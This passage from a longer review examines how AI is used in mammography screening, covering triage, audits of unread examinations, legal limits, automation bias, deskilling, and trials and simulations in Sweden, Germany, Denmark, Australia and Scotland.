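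The alert has an advantage over marks that are visible from the start, because the software records the radiologist's assessment before the alert appears. A service can then count the decisions that the AI changed, which was not possible in MASAI.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI for the overall effect on detection because it was not randomized. Some radiologists used the AI software to go quickly through examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. Suspicious cases therefore tended to end up in the control group.

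The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and the correction made a large difference.

| | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 38.3 | 37.4 |

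The adjusted results held up in several checks, including one in which a made-up intervention had almost no effect, as expected. But the finding that AI did not raise recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. In situ cancer accounted for more than half of the adjusted gain in detection, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI, where most of the additional cancers were invasive.

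A safety net can also come after all the readers have finished. In the 2020 Swedish simulation described in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, women would go on to further imaging, such as MRI, if two radiologists had cleared them but the AI had given them a high score. Many of the cancers that later appeared between screens or at the next round were in this group. Neither kind of safety net helps a woman whose cancer gets a low score.

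### Which cases are worth a person's time

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat triage as a question of where to spend a fixed amount of human effort. A service chooses some cases for the AI to decide alone, then spends the effort this frees on the rest. Raghu and colleagues give each case a triage score:

triage score = expected human error with the effort available − expected AI error

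The AI decides the cases with the highest triage scores. If people used to read every case twice and the AI takes over half the cases, people can read each remaining case four times. The human error in the formula is then the error that remains after four readings.

These invented figures show how the rule works.

| Case | AI error | Human error | Triage score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
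| Plainly normal image | 0.1% | 0.5% | +0.4 | AI |
| Faint sign that is hard for anyone to judge | 30% | 35% | +5 | AI |
| Change visible only beside an earlier image | 20% | 5% | −15 | People |

The AI is often wrong about the faint sign, but people are wrong slightly more often, so having them read these cases does not help. But a rule that sent people the cases the AI was least certain about would send them these first.

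Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so Raghu and colleagues trained separate models to predict them. They also tried a simpler rule based on the AI's uncertainty, calculated as *m* × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the AI's estimate of the probability of disease. This uncertainty is highest when *m* is 50% and close to zero when *m* is near 0% or 100%.

The approach was tested on retinal photographs taken to screen for diabetic eye disease. Doctors were wrong in about 5.5% of cases and the AI in 4%. With the best division of work between them, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The AI made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, while a small number of images accounted for many of its mistakes. Part of the gain came from having several doctors judge the images left to people.

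Overall error rate would be a poor target in breast screening, because a programme that recalled nobody would be wrong about only around 1% of women. A missed cancer therefore has to count for far more than a false alarm.

Breast screening AI can also rarely identify cancer with near certainty. In MASAI, screening found cancer in 0.02% of women with scores of 1 to 7 and in 28% of those labelled extra high risk. Treating these figures as the AI's estimates of *m* gives an uncertainty of about 0.0002 for the low scores and 0.20 for the highest, a thousandfold difference. Deferring to people whenever the AI is uncertain would therefore justify leaving examinations with low scores unread, but not automatically recalling women with high scores, whose examinations people would read.

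Christian Leibig of Vara and his colleagues developed an approach of this type for mammograms, and PRAIM later adapted it. The system refers an examination to a radiologist when it is not sure enough to rule out suspicious findings (Health Imaging, *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads*). AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results of the retrospective test.

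| | AI alone | Average radiologist | AI and radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.6% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist on both measures, and the combination was better than either alone. The AI could have classed 63% of the examinations from two sites kept for external testing as normal without a person. Screening had found all the cancers in the test, so the results do not show how the combination would affect interval cancers. The comparison also used one radiologist, whereas German screening uses two and a consensus conference.

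### Recalling the highest scores automatically

The radiologists in MASAI did not recall 301 of the 490 women in the extra-high-risk group. Recalling all 490 automatically would have raised the number of recalls in the AI arm by 35%, from 861 to 1,162.

As in Stockholm, the case for recalling more women depends on how many of those dismissed had a cancer that tests could have confirmed. If the proportion here were 3.9%, as it was among the AI flags that arbitrators overruled in London, recalling all of these women would find about 12 cancers, or one for every 25 women recalled.

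A programme that uses automatic recall can still reduce false positives overall if it also clears low-scoring examinations without anyone reading them. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes a simulation in which people read only the examinations with middle scores. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, while sensitivity was not meaningfully worse. Clearing the low-scoring examinations must therefore have prevented more false positives than automatic recall added.

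### Auditing examinations that nobody reads

A service that leaves examinations unread could have people check a random sample of them, but the sample would need to be very large. If a programme screened 100,000 women a year, left 60,000 examinations unread and audited 5% of those, or 3,000, the auditors would find about one cancer every two years at PRAIM's rate.

An audit that found no errors would not be very reassuring either. When *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is one in 1,000, so the 60,000 unread examinations could still include as many as 60 detectable cancers. At PRAIM's rate, they would include about 10.

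Auditors would learn more by concentrating on examinations that score just below the cut-off. In MASAI, cancer was more than 20 times as common in examinations scoring 8 or 9 as in those scoring lower, and it probably becomes rarer towards the bottom of the scale. A service could audit one in five examinations just below the cut-off and one in 50 of those with lower scores. To estimate the total number of cancers, it would count each one found in the first group as five and each one found in the second as 50. Mixing the audited examinations into ordinary worklists, with their scores hidden, would stop auditors from expecting to find nothing and reading less carefully.

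Changes in the scores would show up much sooner, because a service can track the share of examinations below the cut-off every week for each type of machine. With a gate, the upward shift that Kelly and colleagues saw would only give people more to read. A downward shift would be more dangerous, because it would leave more examinations unread, possibly including some with cancer.

The normal share of low-scoring examinations varies from place to place. In MASAI, 76% of examinations scored below 8. In Córdoba, with the same version of Transpara and the same cut-off, the fall in workload implies a share of about 64%. The women's ages differed, but about half of the gap or more could have other causes, so each service needs its own baseline.

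Software updates can also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions on Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rules more than half of those women would still have had only one reader. Lång and colleagues are storing MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on images from women whose outcomes are known.

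The most complete check is to look up the original score of every woman who later has an interval cancer. This covers all the unread examinations instead of a sample, but it takes years, and somebody still has to review the images.

### Legal limits

Rules written for double reading restrict even cautious forms of triage. An English service could not routinely adopt MASAI's single reading, let alone leave examinations unread by people, without a change in the rules. German screening follows a binding national guideline. The PRAIM paper says that guidelines should define when AI-supported reading can replace double reading by people, after the risks, benefits and legal implications have been assessed.

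Lång and colleagues consider having a radiologist make the final decision a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal position of AI reading alone is uncertain. Allegretto reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues want more research on the legal and safety questions before programmes stop having people read low-risk examinations.

One compromise is to give low-risk examinations a quicker human reading. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening* simulated a service in which people read the full set of tomosynthesis images only for high-risk women. For the others, they read a single flat image of each view, computed from the same scan. The researchers argue that this would satisfy women who want a person to read their images and would also meet possible legal requirements. They used readings of ordinary mammograms in place of readings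 of the computed images, which assumes that people read both equally well.

So far, programmes are moving towards triage in which a person still reads every examination. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening after MASAI. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a trial of Transpara in the national programme, where AI could greatly reduce the number of examinations that need two radiologists.

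## How AI output changes the way people read

Most of the simulations described so far take a person's error rate from ordinary reading and assume that it stays the same when AI is introduced. That is safe only if the person never sees the AI's output and reads the same mix of cases as before. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers who did see the output. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 14 cancers that a commercial AI system had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A forecast based on their unaided reading would have put the share of missed cancers at 29% instead of 61%.

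AI output can lead readers to follow a wrong opinion, search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing, or dismiss a correct mark. A change that prevents one of these errors can encourage another.

### Following a wrong opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues studied it by showing radiologists an AI system's suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade of suspicion, for each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

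| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not show how the same radiologists would have graded the mammograms without AI, so some of the drop may come from harder cases. But inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, and harder cases alone would not explain that as easily.

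Showing radiologists why the AI reached its opinion seems to help them resist wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment with deliberately wrong advice, in which the automation bias rate was 41.7% among the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% among the most experienced. When heatmaps highlighted the parts of an image that influenced the AI, the rate in the least experienced group fell to 20.0%, but the most experienced group still made a biased decision in about one in six of the manipulated cases. The researchers suggest that some radiologists misread the heatmaps or gave too much weight to the AI's stated confidence.

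Screening readers are often good at rejecting false marks on mammograms. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' specificity on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. How often readers correct the AI also depends on the type of finding it has marked. In the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

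AI output can bias only the people who see it, including anyone who reads with a concurrent aid and any arbitrator who reviews an AI reader's flags. The software can protect the human first reader from this bias by hiding the AI's result until that reader has decided. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can also reduce the bias.

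### Cancers that the software did not mark

Readers who trust a tool to find suspicious areas may treat an unmarked image as safe. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They used computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that placed about two marks on an average case. Their results may not apply to current AI.

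The researchers chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers who knew the tool from an earlier trial judged the cases with its help, unaware that it would perform much worse than before. They found only 52% of the cancers. Nineteen other readers then judged the same cases without the tool and found 68%.

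| Share of readings that led to recall | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with a mark | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy women with no mark | 6% | 12% |

The largest gap is for unmarked cancers, but readers with the tool recalled fewer women in every category, including women whose cancers it had marked correctly. The odds of recall (the chance of recall divided by the chance of no recall) were roughly half as high with the tool as without it in four of the categories, and about a third as high for unmarked cancers. Senior readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. Without those six, the odds ratio for unmarked cancers is about 0.4, close to the ratios for the other categories.

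The two groups contained different people, and Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them at random. The group with the tool may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of missing marks than the fall from 46% to 21% suggests.

It also showed that a decline in software performance can be hard to notice. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

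Alberdi and colleagues proposed two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may stop searching too soon when they see no marks, and never look at the cancer. Or they may see a doubtful sign and take the absence of a mark as confirmation that it is harmless. The tool's makers designed it to point out signs for people to interpret, not to confirm that a sign is harmless.

### What eye-tracking adds

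To avoid comparing different groups, Taib and colleagues had the same readers judge the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart. The AI had marked 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. Cameras recorded where the readers looked.

Everyone read without AI first and with AI second. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second round, as they would have if readers had become more reluctant to recall patients. The eye movements are some evidence against this explanation. Readers fixed their gaze on a point less often on cancers that the AI had missed (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), and each fixation was slightly shorter on false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding no such change where the AI was right.

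However, the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of these cancers that readers found fell by nearly half, so less searching may not explain the whole loss. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because they were unmarked, as in the second explanation from 2004.

AI can also make radiologists more accurate while they search less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. The area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and reading time hardly changed. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though that difference could be due to chance.

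AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts Taib and colleagues' study with another that *Radiology* published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. The two studies are compatible because Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cancers that their AI had missed. Their figures therefore describe reading when the AI fails and provide little evidence about its average effect in a live service.

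### Marks, messages and thresholds

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, because readers can dismiss false marks. But the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

The work of Alberdi and colleagues suggests a further drawback to lowering a tool's threshold for marking images. If the tool marks many healthy images, a mark is weak evidence of cancer and the absence of one becomes more reassuring. A lower threshold would then leave fewer cancers unmarked, but readers would be more likely to miss the unmarked ones.

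How software presents a negative result may also matter. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked students to search for cancers that the researchers had digitally added to a tenth of 300 mammograms. A message beside the image was right about two-thirds of the time. Some groups saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer, while others also saw messages that cancer was absent or unlikely. The students still relied too much on the software, but they missed fewer cancers when it showed only alerts and worded them definitely. The students were not trained readers and the cancers were artificial, so the result is at most a reason to test this in screening, for example by leaving low-scoring examinations unlabelled instead of tagging them as normal.

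The risk of this problem is greatest with concurrent aids and with triage in which readers can see the score. In MASAI, it was greatest for examinations with low scores, because only one person read them and that person knew the score. Software that acts as an additional reader after normal reading cannot distract people while they search, but they may take less care if they know it will check their work.

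As another safeguard, Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own population. Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a decline in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

### Some readers gain and others lose

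An average can hide effects in opposite directions. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) re-analysed a British trial of the older CAD tool. In the trial, 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the tool and once without, in random order. The trial found no significant difference in average sensitivity or specificity.

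Povyakalo and colleagues defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool, and a reader's ability to discriminate as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without the tool. They used two logistic regression models, one for reading with the tool and one for reading without it, to estimate the probability of recall from difficulty and ability. The difference between the two estimates is the tool's estimated effect for a given reader ability and cancer difficulty. They used the pattern in these differences to divide the readers and cancers into groups, and checked the effect in the original decisions.

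| | Change in sensitivity with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | +0.016 | +0.003 to +0.028 |
| 6 most discriminating readers, 15 difficult cancers | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

The gain is about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980, and the loss is about 13 fewer out of 90. The tool had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, where readers most needed help.

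The loss among the best readers is the more striking result, but it is less certain. People who come top on one occasion tend to do less well on the next, because luck contributed to the first result. Without the tool, the six best readers had found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others. Falling back to the others' level would account for about 11 of the 14.5 percentage points they lost with the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues think this explanation unlikely because readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity, but a weak correlation overall does not rule it out for six people chosen for their high scores. Decisions in this trial also varied a great deal. Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28% changed when the same reader saw the same case with the tool and without it.

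This objection applies less to the gain on easier cancers, because the 44 readers' sensitivity on them was already almost the same as the average for all 50. Both results still depend on groups the researchers chose after seeing the data, and on software now more than 20 years old.

Studies have not settled whether current AI hinders the best readers. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but the experienced readers in the study by Taib and colleagues still missed many more of the unmarked cancers. Future trials could report results by reader and by case difficulty, since an average effect of zero does not show that people ignored the software.

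### Dismissing a correct mark

Readers can also trust AI too little, as the London arbitrators did when they overruled most of its correct flags on cancers that were found later. Warren and colleagues report that the arbitrators had been trained with a ten-minute video about the tool and 100 cases that showed its decision, the true outcome and the position of any cancer. This brief training was not enough to help them recognise the cancers that the service had originally missed.

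Prejudice against machines may also not be the main reason that readers dismiss correct AI marks. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks. They knew that the mark came from AI in seven cases and did not know in the other six. Knowing the source therefore made little difference, although 13 cases are too few to rule out an effect. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms and badly sized boxes may also have contributed.

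Any workflow in which a person makes the final decision can miss cancers in this way. The risk matters most when AI replaces a reader or acts as an additional one, because most of the benefit then comes from cases that only the AI has flagged. A higher threshold makes the AI's marks more credible but leaves more cancers unmarked, so a service that shows AI output during reading and again at arbitration could use a different threshold for each.

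### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One precaution is to have readers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could change their own.

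| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but they suggest that giving a provisional answer makes people less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, mostly where they had disagreed with the AI, and even there they changed only about 5%. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (9% against 22%). Their greater independence did not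 make them more accurate, because the AI was more accurate overall than either group.

The extra step did not cost time. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on an image, although individual radiologists varied widely.

People sometimes accept an opinion that comes late. In PRAIM, where the alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images normal, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Those alerts concerned a small share of examinations with very high scores, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw the AI's result for every possible finding on every image. People may take a late warning more seriously if such warnings are rare.

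Telling readers to look at the images first is a weaker measure. Alberdi and colleagues' readers and the radiologists in MASAI were told to do this, but neither group had to record a decision before seeing the marks. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people found more cancers when they searched without marks first and then switched them on than when they saw the marks from the start. An additional reader enforces this order by design, and a concurrent aid could enforce it by hiding its marks until the human reader has entered a provisional decision.

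### How often readers meet a cancer

AI triage can change a reader's performance even if the reader never sees the AI's output, because it changes how common cancer is among the cases they read. Radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues missed a larger share of cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, than in the laboratory, where it was common. A likely reason, which Patterson and Kunar describe, is that people searching for something rare often stop before they have looked everywhere.

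Removing low-scoring examinations should therefore help readers find the remaining cancers, but perhaps only slightly. Wolfe, one of the researchers in that experiment, wrote in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that clearing half of the examinations in a North American programme would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. In MASAI, leaving out scores of 1 to 7 would have raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations fourfold, from about 6 to 26, which is still far below the laboratory condition in which half of the cases were cancers. Readers' beliefs about how common cancer is may also matter, and Wolfe would like to know whether readers behave as if it were much more common than it is.

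The effect works in the opposite direction on low-scoring examinations that people still read. MASAI's radiologists found 36 cancers among roughly 36,800 examinations with scores below 10. If they missed 30% of the visible cancers in this group, 15 more went unnoticed, and if they missed 60%, 54 did. The low yield alone cannot show which miss rate is closer to the truth, because inattentive reading would also lower it.

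A service could counter this by mixing low-scoring and high-scoring examinations in one worklist and hiding the scores, but it would then lose the benefit that MASAI's researchers hoped to gain by showing them to readers. Replacing one of two readers with AI avoids the problem at the first stage, because the remaining reader still reads every examination and sees cancers as often as before.

### Losing the skill to read without AI

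Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77% of physicians in a survey of US health workers worry that they will lose skills by relying too much on AI. If readers do lose skills, an error rate measured before AI was introduced could underestimate their later errors, even on cases they read without AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

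| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Inexperience does not explain it, because The Hospitalist reports that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

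The study was not randomised, however, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, according to Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Busier doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they use AI. The two totals also imply that 734 of the later procedures used AI. If doctors tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The analysis took account of age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network, but patients can differ in other ways.

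The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, but a starting rate that was high partly by luck would tend to fall anyway. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching without prompts, which could return faster than a lost skill.

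Whether readers keep their skill at reading without AI matters for breast screening, because people will still have to read the examinations that the software cannot process, and any system can break down. The risk of losing this skill is most obvious with concurrent aids, because readers who always see the software's marks get little practice reading without them.

When AI replaces one reader, the remaining readers still work without AI help, but they read fewer examinations. The readers in the study by Warren and colleagues judged an average of 6,000 examinations a year. If AI cut first-stage readings by 46%, as Kelly and colleagues estimated, and the same people shared the rest, the average would fall to about 3,200, below the English minimum of 5,000. A service could keep each person's volume up by using fewer readers, but it would then have fewer people to call on if the AI failed.

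If readers recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's marks, they would regularly practise searching unaided. The screening service could also track each reader's unaided sensitivity over several years and notice any decline.

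## The same AI at different points in the workflow

MASAI and the London study differed in their software, the women screened, the readers and the arbitration rules, as well as in what the AI did, so comparing their results cannot show where in the workflow AI works best. A fairer comparison is to run one AI system on one group of women and change only the point at which its output enters the decision. Researchers in Denmark, Australia and Scotland have done this, mostly by simulation.

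### Replacing the weaker or the stronger reader

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulated three arrangements using 249,402 examinations from southern Denmark, all of which had already gone through double reading with arbitration. Follow-up lasted until the next screen or for two years, and 2,033 of the examinations were of women found to have cancer. The AI came from Lunit, whose software the Stockholm trial also used.

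In the first two arrangements, the AI replaced either the first or the second reader. In the third, it cleared low-scoring examinations and recalled women whose examinations scored high, with no human reading in either case. Two people read the half with scores in between.

| | Two people | AI replaces first reader | AI replaces second reader | People read only middle scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
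| Cancers recalled per 1,000 examinations | 6.03 | 6.09 | 5.91 | 6.14 |
| Change in sensitivity | – | No clear change | −1.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Change in arbitration rate | – | +1.0 point | +1.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Change in human readings | – | −48.8% | −48.7% | −49.7% |

The workflow recalled about 45 more cancers when the AI replaced the first reader than when the same AI, at the same operating point, replaced the second. This is because second readers in this programme had more experience and did better than first readers on every measure, so replacing them left the weaker reader working with the AI. None of the earlier simulations that Elhakim and colleagues discuss reported how experienced the replaced readers were. A real service could put its best readers in the one remaining human position, if it had enough of them.

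The third arrangement did best, partly because no arbitrator could overrule a high AI score. It also used different thresholds on Lunit's scale of 0 to 100. When the AI replaced a reader, a score above about 81 counted as a vote for recall. The third arrangement recalled women automatically only above about 95 and cleared them below 3.4. The researchers chose these last two limits so that people would read half of the examinations and the recall rate would stay the same. They set them on the same women they used to measure the results, which tends to overstate the AI's performance. Danish guidelines do not allow AI to replace both readers, so the researchers regard replacing the first reader as the practical option.

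### Five arrangements in Victoria

Australian researchers compared more positions for AI in the workflow, using their own AI system and 149,105 screening episodes from Victoria's state programme, where a third reader arbitrates disagreements. They set the operating points on examinations from other women and counted interval cancers as misses.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings | Third readings |
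|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people and an arbitrator | 79.8% | 96.0% | – | – |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | None | None |
| AI replaces one of the two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% | +12% |
| AI decides the extremes, people read the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% | −68% |
| Triage to one or two readers | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% | −77% |

The AI outperformed the average individual reader, who had a sensitivity of 66.3% and a specificity of 95.6%, but not the whole human process. Replacing a reader with the AI found 33 more cancers than ordinary screening and caused 354 fewer unnecessary recalls. Letting the AI decide the extreme cases found 25 more cancers and caused 779 fewer unnecessary recalls. Triage found 35 fewer cancers and caused 425 more unnecessary recalls. The estimated cost of reading and assessment fell by 15% when the AI replaced a reader, 28% when it decided the extreme cases and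 7.5% with triage.

The Danish and Australian groups used "triage" for different workflows, so their results only appear to contradict each other. In the Danish version, AI decides the examinations with the lowest and highest scores, an arrangement that raised sensitivity in both countries. In the Australian version, as in MASAI, at least one person reads every examination and the AI score determines whether a second person does.

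In the Victorian data, the AI did worse than the average third reader on cases that had gone to arbitration. The third readers had two colleagues' opinions and any earlier images, while the AI used neither. The AI compared best with people on women's first screens, where there are no earlier images, and outperformed even the full process of two readers and an arbitrator on those screens.

### If readers yield to the AI

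All of these figures assume that nobody changes a decision because of the AI's output. The Australian researchers then simulated people who, when they disagreed with the AI, switched to its answer with a probability that the researchers varied up to 50%. In one version people switched only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third whether it was right or wrong, which is a simple model of automation bias.

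These changes affected triage the most. The workflow's sensitivity rose to about 83% if readers adopted half of the AI's corrections and fell to about 73% if they adopted half of its errors. Specificity ranged from 97.7% to 93.5%. Adopting 15% of the corrections was enough to match ordinary double reading.

Sensitivity was much more robust when the AI replaced a reader. Arbitrators would have had to defer to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements before sensitivity fell below that of ordinary screening. This was true both if they deferred regardless of whether the AI was right and if they deferred only when it was wrong. Good advice from the AI also had little effect, barely raising sensitivity.

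Another simulation in the same study, of one person reading with AI as an aid, helps explain why. The average reader's sensitivity rose from 66.3% to 74.6% with half of the AI's corrections, and fell to 62.6% with half of its errors. Doubling those changes shows that the AI flagged about 17% of all cancers that the reader missed, and missed about 7% that the reader found. (Both missed another 17%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about 8%.)

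When AI replaces a reader, only the arbitrator sees its output. The AI can mislead the arbitrator into missing a cancer only if the remaining reader flagged that cancer and the AI did not, which is true of 7% of cancers. If arbitrators followed the AI in 30% of these cases, sensitivity would fall by about two percentage points, losing most of the workflow's 2.5-point lead over ordinary screening. The 17% of cancers that only the AI flagged also go to arbitration. The simulated arbitrators already recalled nearly all of them, so making better use of the AI's output could add little.

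In triage, only people make the final decision, so a cancer that the AI flags and people would otherwise miss is found only if a reader responds to the flag. All readers see the AI's output, and 90% of examinations have only one reader. If that reader drops a correct suspicion because the AI shows nothing, there is no second reader who could raise it again.

Deferring to the AI whether or not it was right made little difference to triage, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. For one person reading alone, it raised sensitivity towards the AI's 75%. Automation bias can therefore help a programme with single reading, as long as the software stays better than the programme's readers.

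### Why triage lost cancers in Victoria and found more in MASAI

The simulated Victorian triage workflow sent the top 10% of scores to two readers, and the MASAI trial sent about 7%. Despite the similar designs, sensitivity fell by 2.6 percentage points in the Victorian simulation and rose by 6.7 points in MASAI.

The simulation without any response to AI could not have shown a gain in cancer detection, because all the opinions in it came from people who had never seen the AI's output. For the 10% of examinations with the highest scores, the researchers kept the original result of double reading. For the other 90%, they picked one of the two original opinions at random and discarded the other, along with any arbitration. That 90% contained about 7% of the cancers that screening had found, or roughly 77. Single reading missed 35 of them, and the simulation could not offset this loss by finding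 more cancers among the highest-scoring examinations, where the results were unchanged.

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's output. The simulation that most closely matches this is the one in which people adopt the AI's corrections, and triage also outperformed ordinary double reading there. This fits the earlier conclusion that most of MASAI's extra detections came from the reading aid.

But the simulation matches MASAI only loosely. Even when simulated readers adopted half of the AI's corrections and none of its errors, sensitivity was only 3.4 points above ordinary screening, about half of MASAI's gain. The Swedish radiologists may have accepted more than half of the corrections. They may also have searched high-scoring images more carefully, which the model leaves out because its readers can only keep their opinion or swap it for the AI's. The software, the women screened and the usual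 standard of double reading also differed.

### An extra reading in Aberdeen

The Aberdeen study, by de Vries and colleagues, used one AI system live at one point in the workflow and simulated its use at the others. Two people read each of the 10,889 women's mammograms as usual, with arbitration where needed, and nobody saw the AI's results until the service had decided whom to recall. This process found 106 cancers.

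The AI had flagged 1,345 women whom the service had not recalled. Two or three senior readers reviewed each case using the AI's outlines, under instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. They recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 had cancer, including seven with invasive cancer. The Stockholm panel recalled a similar share of the women whom only the AI had flagged (4.6%) and found cancer in a similar share of those it recalled.

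These 11 cancers are stronger evidence than any simulated detection, because the women were actually tested and diagnosed. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration after the ordinary readings, so the AI's flag gave the service a second chance to act on a suspicion it had dismissed. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the reviewers missed among the other 1,290 women, because the three-year follow-up is incomplete.

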